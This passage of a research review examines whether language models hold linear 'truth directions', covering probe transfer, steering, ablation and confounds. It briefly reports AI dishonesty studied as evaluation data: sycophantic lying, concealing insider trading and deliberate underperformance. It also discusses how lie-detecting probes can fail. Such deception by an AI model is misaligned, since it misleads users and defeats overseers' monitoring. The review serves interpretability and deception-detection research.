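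Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so this was not a failure of transfer. True and false statements had become harder to separate along any direction. They conclude that the models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training text, and it supports their view that separability fell about as fast on questions the model answered correctly in their original form. But a typo in a name may make it unclear which person or place the sentence is about. The model also got worse at judging whether the statements were correct, as one would expect if it could no longer interpret some of them.

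Negation was an exception. New probes separated negated statements as well as the originals, so the information was still there.

### Statements that take more steps to check

Poulis and colleagues kept the required knowledge the same and varied the number of steps. All their factual statements are about which country a city is in. The simplest statements name one city, and harder ones say, for example, that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. They also used sums with one, two or three operations.

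At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a direction learned from the simplest statements worked on negated statements and on pairs joined by "and", but not on counts over five cities. Training on counts over two cities did not help, perhaps because a model can check those without counting. The resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city statements, whereas one trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. The activations therefore encoded whether the five-city statements were true, but along a different direction from the one that worked for simpler statements.

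A direction learned from sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple, negated and joined statements about cities, much like the transfer from numbers to Spanish words. But a direction learned from sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. The activations may have held little for a direction to detect in the three-operation sums, since even a probe trained on them reached only 0.59 with the prompt "Is the following correct?" The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length.

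Directions transferred better between arithmetic and simple facts when the prompt asked the model to judge each statement. The direction from one-operation sums then separated true from false almost perfectly for all three kinds of city statement, and the one from two-operation sums averaged 0.96. Transfer to the harder tasks remained poor.

Whether a direction works on other facts also depends on the layer. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had taken their measurements, each accounted for about 33%. The general direction dominated in the middle layers. A probe at an early layer may therefore fail on new statements even though a later layer has a direction that works for both the training statements and the new ones.

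### Answers to different kinds of question

The evidence against transfer is strongest when the labels record whether the model's own answers are correct. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had three models answer questions from seven datasets and used another language model to grade the answers. They trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset, mainly using the last layer of Qwen-2.5-7B.

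Probes transferred among three sets of general knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and biology or mathematics. Orgad and colleagues had earlier found much the same pattern. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the directions for the two most similar datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a similarity above 0.7. Across pairs, cosine similarity correlated at 0.59 with how well the probes transferred.

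Azizian and colleagues call the directions nearly orthogonal, but a cosine similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60°. Two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine similarity within 0.03 of zero, so even 0.3 indicates that the directions have something in common. They also trained probes that could use only a few entries of the activation, and probes for different tasks used mostly different entries. This is weaker evidence, because individual entries have no special significance and two entries may carry much the same information.

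Training on six of the tasks and testing on the seventh also gave poor results, and a more complex probe made from 16 small networks did no better. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a new task. With its default threshold, it accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious way of setting the threshold reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

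These results may be weak evidence about a direction for the truth of statements. A model that answers a question wrongly usually doesn't have the answer, so a probe trained on its answers may detect uncertainty rather than truth. The signs of uncertainty could well differ between recalling a name and solving a word problem.

A direction can also transfer between subjects whose own directions are far apart. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed the difference between mean activations for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the directions for school science questions and for biology questions from MMLU were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.16. Yet on the biology questions, the science direction scored 20 points higher than choosing the most probable answer, while the biology direction gave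 no improvement. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to noise in the biology direction, which was computed from few examples, some of them unclear. Noise also lowers cosine similarity, so nearly perpendicular directions need not mean that the model encodes correctness separately for each subject.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and specialized truth directions coexist. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using five kinds of truth.

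| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | "This is not wrong", about telling a jury the correct information |

In all but the ethical examples, the user asks for a fact and the statement appears as the model's reply. The probes used logistic regression on activations averaged over the reply. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of truth it was trained on, and also worked well on the other kinds. For instance, the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements.

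Ying and colleagues then tested two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a message from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. In the honest examples, the user preferred the model's original answer. For what they call expectation-inverted lying, they used Zou and colleagues' instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, and labelled true statements as lies because the user expects false ones.

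Probes for the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these two sets. They did better on most of the other tests of dishonesty, such as scenarios where a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them.

Chat training may further separate sycophantic lying from other falsehoods in a model's activations. Probes trained on factual and ethical truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, although the two changes might occur together without one causing the other. In two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

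### A better measure of similarity

Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in transfer between these datasets (R² = 0.56). Ying and colleagues raised this to 98% with a measure they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probe weights w₁ and w₂, it is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test dataset. The matrix gives little weight to directions along which those activations hardly vary.

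For example, suppose the two entries are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.01. The weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem almost opposite. The new measure gives (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83, because the weights differ only in how they treat the second entry, which barely affects the scores.

The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the 98% less surprising. If one probe separates the test statements almost perfectly, another whose scores closely follow it must separate them well too. The measure is good evidence that ordinary angles can mislead, but it has limited use for predicting transfer in advance. It needs a probe trained with labels from the new dataset, and anyone with those labels can test the old probe directly.

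### Does failed transfer rule out a general direction?

Ying and colleagues argue that even if a model has a general direction, a learned direction may fail on new data because the training set was not enough to identify the general one. This is correct, and negated statements are a clear example. The results of Azizian and colleagues also support this. They added up the weights of their seven probes and got a single direction that did almost as well on each task as the task's own probe. They interpret this as evidence that the seven directions are nearly orthogonal and so don't interfere, but it also shows that one direction can work on all seven tasks.

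However, a direction can work on every training dataset even if the model has no general representation of truth. Suppose the model encodes truth along a separate axis for each topic. A true statement about a city is (1, 0, 0), one about a Spanish word is (0, 1, 0) and a correct sum is (0, 0, 1). False statements have −1 in place of 1. The table shows the AUROC of three directions.

| Training topics | Direction | Cities | Spanish words | Sums |
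|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cities and Spanish words | (1, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last direction works on everything, even though this model has no feature for truth in general. Ying and colleagues would still count it as a general truth direction, because they define such directions by what one can read along them. The second row matters more for checking new kinds of statement, because it gives the result for a topic missing from the training data.

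By that standard, the transfer among the five kinds of truth is good evidence of something shared. The joint probe adds little evidence because it was trained on every dataset it was tested on. Ying and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who achieved robust transfer to new tasks by training on more than 40 datasets. But Azizian and colleagues found that six tasks were not enough, and Ying and colleagues warn that even a detector with broad training may miss new kinds of deception.

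They also removed directions from the activations to find out which ones the different kinds of truth share. First, they erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one kind, such as definitional truth, and retrained the probes. Detection of that kind fell to chance, as the method guarantees. Probes for the other kinds still worked on their own data, so detecting those kinds did not require the erased directions. These probes still transferred to some of the other kinds but no longer to others.

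In a second experiment, they trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction, and repeated the process. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, each worked across the datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After removing these and other shared directions, they found directions that worked on one dataset but scored near chance on most of the others.

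This supports their claim that general and specialized directions coexist, but it also makes it hard to identify a single general direction, since at least five perpendicular ones qualify. When they fitted a model of overlapping directions to the transfer and erasure results, it relied most on directions shared by three to six datasets, not on one shared by all. They conclude that some transfers fail because different groups of datasets share different truth directions, not only because the training data lack variety.

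### Are the two lying tests fair?

The sycophancy test assumes that a model still believes its original answer after changing it, but a user who claims to be an expert may have persuaded the model. Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer on only 8.5% of questions, and did so more often when it was less confident, which fits persuasion as well as lying. If the model was persuaded, a direction that tracked its beliefs should not flag the new answer as false. Many of the questions also take several steps to solve, which can make truth harder to detect from its activations even when the model isn't lying.

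The expectation-inverted set has a more basic problem because every label is reversed. A direction that tracked factual truth perfectly would score 0 on it. Counting that as a failure would be unfair, since "Paris is in France" is still true when someone has asked for a falsehood. Marks and Tegmark explicitly separate truth from compliance with instructions.

Yet the factual probes scored about 0.55, not 0. With the labels corrected, that becomes 0.45, so they no longer detected factual truth either, apparently because the instruction to be dishonest had changed the activations too much. But a probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, or 0.72 with its sign reversed, so some common structure remained.

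The set is therefore a useful test of whether a truth direction still works under an instruction to lie, as long as the labels record factual truth. With the original labels, the joint probe has to give true statements high scores when the user asks for a fact and low scores when the user asks for dishonesty, so it cannot be detecting factual truth alone. It might be detecting whether the reply fits the request, or a mixture of several features that happens to give the required labels.

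## Why does a truth direction arise, and does the model use it?

Language models learn to predict the next token from text that isn't labeled as true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a truth direction can arise anyway because it improves these predictions. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that registers the first claim as false can better predict the second. If this is why the direction exists, the model should also use it when it writes, and researchers can test that by changing activations.

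Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled events as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.1% of the events were certainly false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. This is rather indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A true sentence such as "No one was injured" can therefore contain a "false" event.

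### What tracking truth is worth

To study the idea in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language in which every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. For example, "France Paris Spain Madrid" pairs countries with their capitals. Both attributes are correct with probability ρ and random otherwise.

Suppose half the texts are true and there are 1,000 possible attributes. After "France Rome Spain", a model that has memorized the capitals but ignores the first pair gives "Madrid" a probability of 50%. A model that also registers the mismatch between France and Rome gives it 0.1%, which is correct for a random attribute. After "France Paris Spain" it gives "Madrid" nearly 100%. When there are many attributes, the average saving in prediction error on the last token is

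H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits.

This is 1 bit when half the texts are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are. The incentive to track truth is therefore weak when nearly all the training text is true, but it doesn't disappear as long as some of the text is false.

### How one layer can detect a false statement

The simplest model they studied has a single attention layer, which applies a matrix W to each token so far and averages the results. Each token has an input vector, which marks its presence in the text, and an output vector, which makes that token more likely to come next.

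| Token in the text | W adds | W subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| France | Output vector for Paris | Input vector for France |
| Paris | Input vector for France | Output vector for Paris |
| Rome | Input vector for Italy | Output vector for Rome |

The first row is ordinary factual recall, since "France" makes "Paris" more likely. The other two rows map each capital to its country. For "France Paris", everything in the first two rows cancels if the strengths are equal. For "France Rome", nothing cancels, so four vectors remain. If they have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, their sum has length 2.

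In general, if W applies strengths α₁ and α₂ to the input vectors of subjects and β₁ and β₂ to the output vectors of attributes, the squared length of the sum is greater for a false pair than for a true one by

2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

The leftover vectors differ for every false pair, so they don't form a truth direction by themselves. The direction appears when the model normalizes the activation, dividing it by its length. Suppose every activation also contains a fixed component of 1, such as the vector that marks the token's position. Normalization leaves this component at 1 for a true pair but reduces it to 1/√(1 + 2²) = 0.45 for a false one, so a linear probe can separate them with a threshold. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in their model no linear probe can do this without normalization.

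Normalization, which makes truth readable, also lowers the model's confidence after a false statement. A false pair makes the activation longer, so dividing by the length shrinks every vector in it, including the one for the next correct attribute, and the model's probabilities become more even. The leftover vector for Paris also raises the score of "Paris". After "France Rome Spain", the model scores "Paris" and "Madrid" equally, whereas after "France Paris Spain" it scores "Madrid" highest.

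### Memorizing first, then separating true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained the attention and token vectors too, using 512 subjects, 512 attributes and texts that were true 99% of the time. Within the first 1,000 batches, the one-layer model memorized the facts and predicted the correct attribute in nearly every text, including the false ones. A linear probe could separate true from false texts only after about 7,500 batches, or about a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute a lower probability in false texts.

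Making false texts rarer delayed the second phase, which still occurred when 99.9% of the texts were true but not when all were. However, the simplest model, which had fixed attention, developed a truth direction from true texts alone, so the clustering of falsehoods was not necessary in that model. When attention was trainable and all the texts were true, the model learned to attend only to the current token, so an earlier falsehood could not affect its output.

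The two phases also occurred in small transformers with 2 to 9 layers, trained on English sentences from CounterFact. Each training text joined two sentences that were either both true or both false. But Ravfogel and colleagues trained each model on a single relation, such as where people work, and did not test whether a direction learned for one relation works on another. Their account explains how a model could learn to separate true from false statements of one kind, but not why probes trained on number comparisons work on Spanish vocabulary. They present the mechanism as a proof of concept and do not expect large models to use it in the same form.

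Two predictions were tested in Llama-3-8B, with sentences about which language a person speaks. The first was that false sentences should make the model less likely to complete the next one correctly. After two false sentences, the probability of the right language was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. The hypothesis predicts this, but a model could also produce this result by continuing a list of mismatched names and languages, without representing truth in general.

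The second prediction was that moving activations towards "true" would counteract the false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues added three times the difference in means to every activation at layer 11. This tended to make the correct language more probable, even after false sentences.

### How often a fact appears in training

In this account, the model has to store a fact before it can detect a mismatch with it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how often a subject and object have to appear together before a model encodes their relation linearly. They tested 25 factual relations using the linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues, which predict an object such as "trumpet" from the activation for "Miles Davis". The models were GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, whose training text is public. For OLMo, they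 searched about 2 trillion tokens and counted every training sequence that contained both the subject and the object.

They judged each map by using it to edit the subject's activation and measuring how often the model then produced the intended object. Across relations, this success rate correlated more strongly with how often subjects and objects appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of subjects alone (0.66) or objects alone (0.59). On average, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Edits also succeeded for some relations below these thresholds.

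The timing of the examples did not seem to matter. Merullo and colleagues examined OLMo at eight stages of training. At the first, after 41 billion tokens, the relations that had passed the threshold already had good maps. This makes it less likely that the thresholds merely reflect a model's overall ability late in training. However, the researchers did not change the training data, so frequency may not be the cause. The models also answered most accurately on the relations with good maps, and frequent facts may be simpler in other ways.

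These maps encode the content of facts rather than their truth. But if a model detects falsehood by comparing a statement with what it has stored, truth directions should also be less reliable for rare facts. This prediction fits Vicidomini's finding that truth was easier to read in models that could complete more facts.

### Changing a model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark tested whether LLaMA-2 models use a truth direction when they judge a statement. Each prompt contained two labeled examples about Spanish words, then a third statement and "This statement is:". They added a direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one, and recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Most of the directions came from statements about cities or numbers, so the directions had to generalize to a new topic.

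The normalized indirect effect measures how far the intervention moves the answer. Let D₀ be the average probability difference for false statements, D₁ the average for true statements, and D* the average for false statements after adding the direction. The effect is then

(D* − D₀) / (D₁ − D₀).

For example, if D₀ = −0.6, D₁ = 0.8 and D* = 0.45, the effect is 1.05/1.4 = 0.75, so the intervention has moved the model's answer for false statements three quarters of the way to its usual answer for true ones. An effect of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The formula for the true-to-false intervention swaps the roles of true and false statements. In the table, the first number in each pair is the false-to-true effect and the second is the true-to-false effect.

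| Training statements | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger" comparisons | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
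| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, difference in means was far better than logistic regression at changing which statements the model labeled true or false, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The best direction, found using statements about cities and their negations, almost completely reversed the model's labels. In the 70-billion-parameter model, logistic regression was nearly as good as difference in means, or slightly better, at making the model label true statements false.

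Marks and Tegmark's choice of intervention strength may exaggerate the gap in effect between the difference-in-means and logistic regression directions. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement's activation would give it the same probe score as the average true statement. If the logistic regression weights have a cosine similarity of c with the difference in means, the scaled vector is only c times as long as the difference in means, and it moves the activation only c² times as far in that direction. With c = 0.5, this is a quarter of the distance. Logistic regression may thus have had less effect partly because its intervention was smaller.

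### The direction from likely text

The last row of the table casts some doubt on the claim that these interventions work by changing how the model represents truth. The direction in that row comes from non-factual passages and was found without using any information about truth. A probe along it did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. Yet in the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the difference in means from these passages moved false Spanish statements 70% of the way to true.

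The true Spanish statements are also much more probable as text than the false ones, so a model could judge them fairly well by how expected each translation is. If it does, an intervention that makes a false translation look expected would change the model's judgment without changing any representation of truth. The directions found from statements about cities or "larger" comparisons might work partly in the same way.

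Some results count against this explanation. Training on statements about cities together with their negations should give a purer truth direction, because true statements are more probable than false ones in the first group and less probable in the second. In both models, that direction had a larger effect than the one from likely text. A more decisive test would use negated statements about Spanish words, where truth and probability correlate at −0.89, so moving an activation towards "true" should have the opposite effect to moving it towards "likely".

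Marks and Tegmark could not explain why the likely-text direction worked so well. They were also surprised that adding "smaller" comparisons to the training data made the probe more accurate on Spanish words but weakened the intervention in the 13-billion-parameter model, where its effect on false statements fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Classification accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether an intervention would work.

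A successful intervention shows that changing the activation in this way is enough to change the answer. But the added vector may change things other than truth, as the likely-text direction illustrates. The result is also limited to the task in the experiment, which was to label a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". A model might use a truth direction for that task but not when it chooses which facts to write.

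### Steering a model's answers

In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which made a model's answers more truthful by steering its activations along truth directions as it answered questions. They also found that the difference in means could steer better than a trained probe's weights.

Neither this comparison nor Marks and Tegmark's fully separated a better direction from a stronger push. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this by comparing directions at an equal side effect, which they measured as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. They used the formula

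w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where Σ is the covariance within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number they varied. A small λ gives a direction suited to classification, much like linear discriminant analysis, and a very large one gives the difference in means. For example, suppose the difference in means is (1, 1) and the variances within each class are 9 and 1, with no correlation. With λ = 1, the direction is (0.1, 0.5), which gives more weight to the less variable entry. With λ = 1,000, the two weights are almost equal.

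Sadeghi and Becker tested 8- to 12-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on truthfulness, using TruthfulQA, and on the sentiment of reviews. The best probes had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But the difference in means steered the models better than these probes did. The best truthfulness probe changed the models' preference for true over false answers by only 21–64% as much. No other direction steered clearly better than the difference in means.

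For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and directions between the two steered 27–56% better. Much of this advantage disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for probing and steering. The best steering direction was still closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. The same order held for 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept they tried.

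These results fit the idea that the best direction for reading a property can differ from the one along which the model writes it. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only movement along the difference in means affects the output, and from this they correctly predicted where steering would work best. So the model may still use a property even when steering along the direction of a very accurate probe for it works poorly.

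Even the difference in means may be too simple. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, point out that it cannot detect differences in spread. Suppose a feature is always 0 in false statements and equally often 1 and −1 in true ones. Its average is 0 in both groups, so it has no effect on the difference in means. Pham and colleagues therefore transform the activations with random weights and a function that treats positive and negative numbers differently, which gives the two groups different averages. They add the difference between these averages to a transformed activation, then convert the result back into an ordinary one.

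One paper reports a method that steers models towards truthful answers better than existing methods do. If this result holds, ordinary steering may leave out information that the model uses. But the new method changes different activations in different ways, so its success is not evidence that the model uses a single truth direction.

### Comparing with a random direction

Any large enough change to an activation may alter an answer, so an intervention needs a comparison with an unrelated direction. Sadeghi and Becker made this comparison for a direction towards "unknown", using PopQA's questions about obscure people and things. They computed the direction from questions the models could and could not answer correctly, and allowed the models to reply "I don't know". Each model answered every question once normally and five more times with random sampling. If none of the six answers was correct,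 the question counted as an uncertain error if the model rarely repeated its wrong answer, and as a confident error if it usually did.

The table gives the increase in "I don't know" replies, in percentage points, with the random direction adjusted to have the same side effect.

| Model | Uncertain errors, "unknown" direction | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors, "unknown" direction | Correct answers, "unknown" direction |
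|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen | 30 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma | 18 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The "unknown" direction affected uncertain errors much more than a random direction did, so disturbing the model does not fully explain its effect. But the random direction also affected uncertain errors more than confident ones, particularly when Sadeghi and Becker made it stronger. Some of the difference between the two kinds of error therefore comes from how easily the model changes its answer.

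Steering towards "unknown" corrected some wrong answers, but this doesn't show that it helped the models retrieve facts, because a random direction also corrected some. These were questions where the model's normal answer was wrong but at least one of the five samples was correct. Steering towards "unknown" corrected 11% of them in Llama, 3% in Qwen and 3% in Gemma, while the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model. Sadeghi and Becker attribute the corrections to small pushes on answers that were nearly tied.

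### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues found that one direction could detect falsehoods in all their datasets, from definitions to insider trading. They then asked whether such a general direction also affects what a model says. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question they measured

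log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer),

and how much this changed when they added a truth direction at layer 15.

The 14 directions specific to one dataset raised the measure by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe's general direction may be a combination of several specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output. If so, a general direction would be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

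They also offer a simpler explanation. The general direction came partly from examples of sycophantic lying, which have little to do with recalling facts, and the sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one. A general direction fitted only to factual datasets might therefore have done better.

The effects were small. They were largest when the model already strongly preferred the correct answer, at about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one, and minimal when it preferred the wrong answer. The specific directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely rather than making the correct one more likely. So they can influence the model's confidence, but they rarely changed which answer it preferred.

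These directions were also probe weights, which Sadeghi and Becker found steer truthfulness only weakly. This might help explain why all the effects were small, but not why the general direction had the opposite effect from most of the specific ones.

### Removing the truth direction

Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to change an answer, but testing whether the model needs it requires removing it. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) runs this removal test on models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. When asked to play a European scholar living in 1500, the models said that 41–89% of the falsehoods believed at that time were true, compared with 3–6% without the persona. Truth probe readings for these statements also shifted towards "true".

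The persona apparently changed the probe readings and the model's answers through mostly separate mechanisms. Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0–13%. If the persona changed the answers by changing the model's representation of truth, removing those directions should have eliminated most of the effect.

*when role playing do models believe what they say* compares falsehoods that the persona would believe with other falsehoods on the same topics. This is a useful control for such experiments because both kinds are false today, so a difference between them must come from what the persona would accept.

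The model may use truth directions even though removing them has little effect, because it may have more than one copy of the information. Suppose a model stores truth in two entries, as (1, 1) for a true statement and (−1, −1) for a false one, and answers "true" when their sum is positive. Setting the first entry to zero leaves sums of 1 and −1, so no answer changes. But adding 4 to the first entry of a false statement gives (3, −1), whose sum is 2, so the answer becomes "true", which shows that the model uses the first entry. Real models may well have such copies, since Ying and colleagues found five truth directions at right angles to one another that all worked across their datasets.

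Removing the wrong direction can also leave most of the information in place. If a probe's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the difference in means, removing the probe's direction leaves the difference in means with 87% of its length. Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect holds across the four families but less certain about the mechanism. The results concern only linear probes.

Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model gives its answer, which makes it less likely that a badly placed probe explains the result. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1–18% of the persona's effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when Ghosh used LoRA fine-tuning. A probe can therefore predict answers very well from an activation without measuring the part of it that produces most of the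 persona's effect.

A lie detector that reads a truth direction can work even if the model doesn't use that direction, as long as whatever makes the model give a false answer also changes the reading. It could fail if something changes the answer without changing the reading.

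## Does the direction track truth or something that goes with it?

A direction that separates true statements from false ones may track any property that the true ones share and the false ones lack. For example, true statements are often more probable as text and more widely believed. To distinguish such a property from truth, researchers need true statements that lack it or false statements that have it, and for some properties these are hard to find.

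### Likely text

Language models learn to predict text, so probability is the most obvious alternative to truth. True statements about cities tend to be more probable than false ones, but when the statements are negated, the false ones tend to be more probable. A direction that tracked probability would therefore do well on affirmative statements and worse than chance on negated ones. Probes fitted only to affirmative statements often do this, so their success on affirmative statements doesn't rule out that they track probability.

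Marks and Tegmark's "likely" dataset contains non-factual passages that end in either the token an earlier model, LLaMA-13B, ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. A probe trained on these passages did worse than chance where true statements are less probable than false ones, so the direction for likely text is not a truth direction.

Even so, a truth direction could partly track probability. Suppose a statement's score along the direction is its truth (1 if true, −1 if false) plus half its probability (1 if probable, −1 if improbable). "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but probable, so it scores −0.5, while "The city of Paris is not in Poland" is true but improbable and scores 0.5. The affirmative versions score 1.5 and −1.5. The direction classifies all four correctly, because the true statements score above zero and the false ones below. A more direct test would score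 the likely and unlikely passages along the truth direction, but Marks and Tegmark tested their probes only on true and false statements. Steering along the likely-text direction also changes a model's verdicts, which is another reason to suspect that the truth direction partly tracks probability.

### Wording

A probe may also detect words that happen to be more common in true statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how well wording alone predicts whether a statement is true by training classifiers on short runs of letters and words, without a language model. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, these classifiers did little better than guessing, but on comparisons of numbers they reached 97–99%. For example, fifty-one is the smallest number in those datasets, so every statement that begins "Fifty-one is larger than" is false. A probe's success on new comparisons after training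 on similar ones is therefore weak evidence about the language model.

Wording can't explain transfer between datasets so easily. When Garg trained the classifiers on number comparisons and tested them on Spanish words, they were right 49% of the time, whereas probes on LLaMA-2's activations had reached 97%. Garg expresses the difference as a share of the possible improvement over wording:

(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94.

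The result was similar when training used statements about cities and their negations, and testing used negated statements about Spanish words. Predictions based on wording were 50% accurate, while the probes were 96–99% accurate.

The same check weakens one of Gurnee and Tegmark's results on geography. For places around the world, the letters in a name predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.91 for the best linear probe. But for places in New York City, the R² was 0.33 from the letters and only 0.36 from the best probe. Names there often contain a borough or street number, so the probe's score is no evidence that the model has a map of the city.

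If classifiers trained on activations outperform classifiers trained only on the wording, the activations contain knowledge that the wording-based classifiers could not get from the text. That knowledge might be only that "Paris" and "France" go together. Results on negated statements help test this, because "Paris is not in France" pairs the same two words but is false.

### Common belief

Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements, so people who know the subject believe the true ones and reject the false ones. They acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a direction for truth from one for statements that are widely believed, believed by educated people, or easy to verify.

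Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this problem affects the whole approach, so probes would probably fail to measure belief even if models had beliefs. They later restate the argument in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024). Training labels have to come from settled, unambiguous claims, and for such claims "true" gives the same labels as "true and easily verifiable online" or "true and believed by most Westerners". A fitting method uses only the activations and the labels, so a researcher looking for any of these properties would get the same direction.

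Truth and the properties that go with it may differ on open questions, such as whether humans have free will, but there are no agreed labels for testing a probe on those questions. They are also among the questions on which people most want to know what a model believes. Requiring the probe's answers to be logically consistent doesn't solve the problem, because widely held beliefs can be consistent too.

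High accuracy on settled claims cannot identify the property a direction tracks, but some alternatives do differ from truth on questions with known answers. Popular belief, for example, differs from truth on common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, which contains many such misconceptions, scoring answers with Zou and colleagues' reading vectors identified the true answer much more often than standard scoring did. This is evidence that the vectors don't track popular belief, but they could still track what scientists accept, since scientists reject these misconceptions too.

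### Statements that are neither true nor false

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) wrote over 6,000 statements about invented cities, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They labeled these statements neither true nor false, because a model can't have learned anything for or against them. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on these statements, along with true and false ones.

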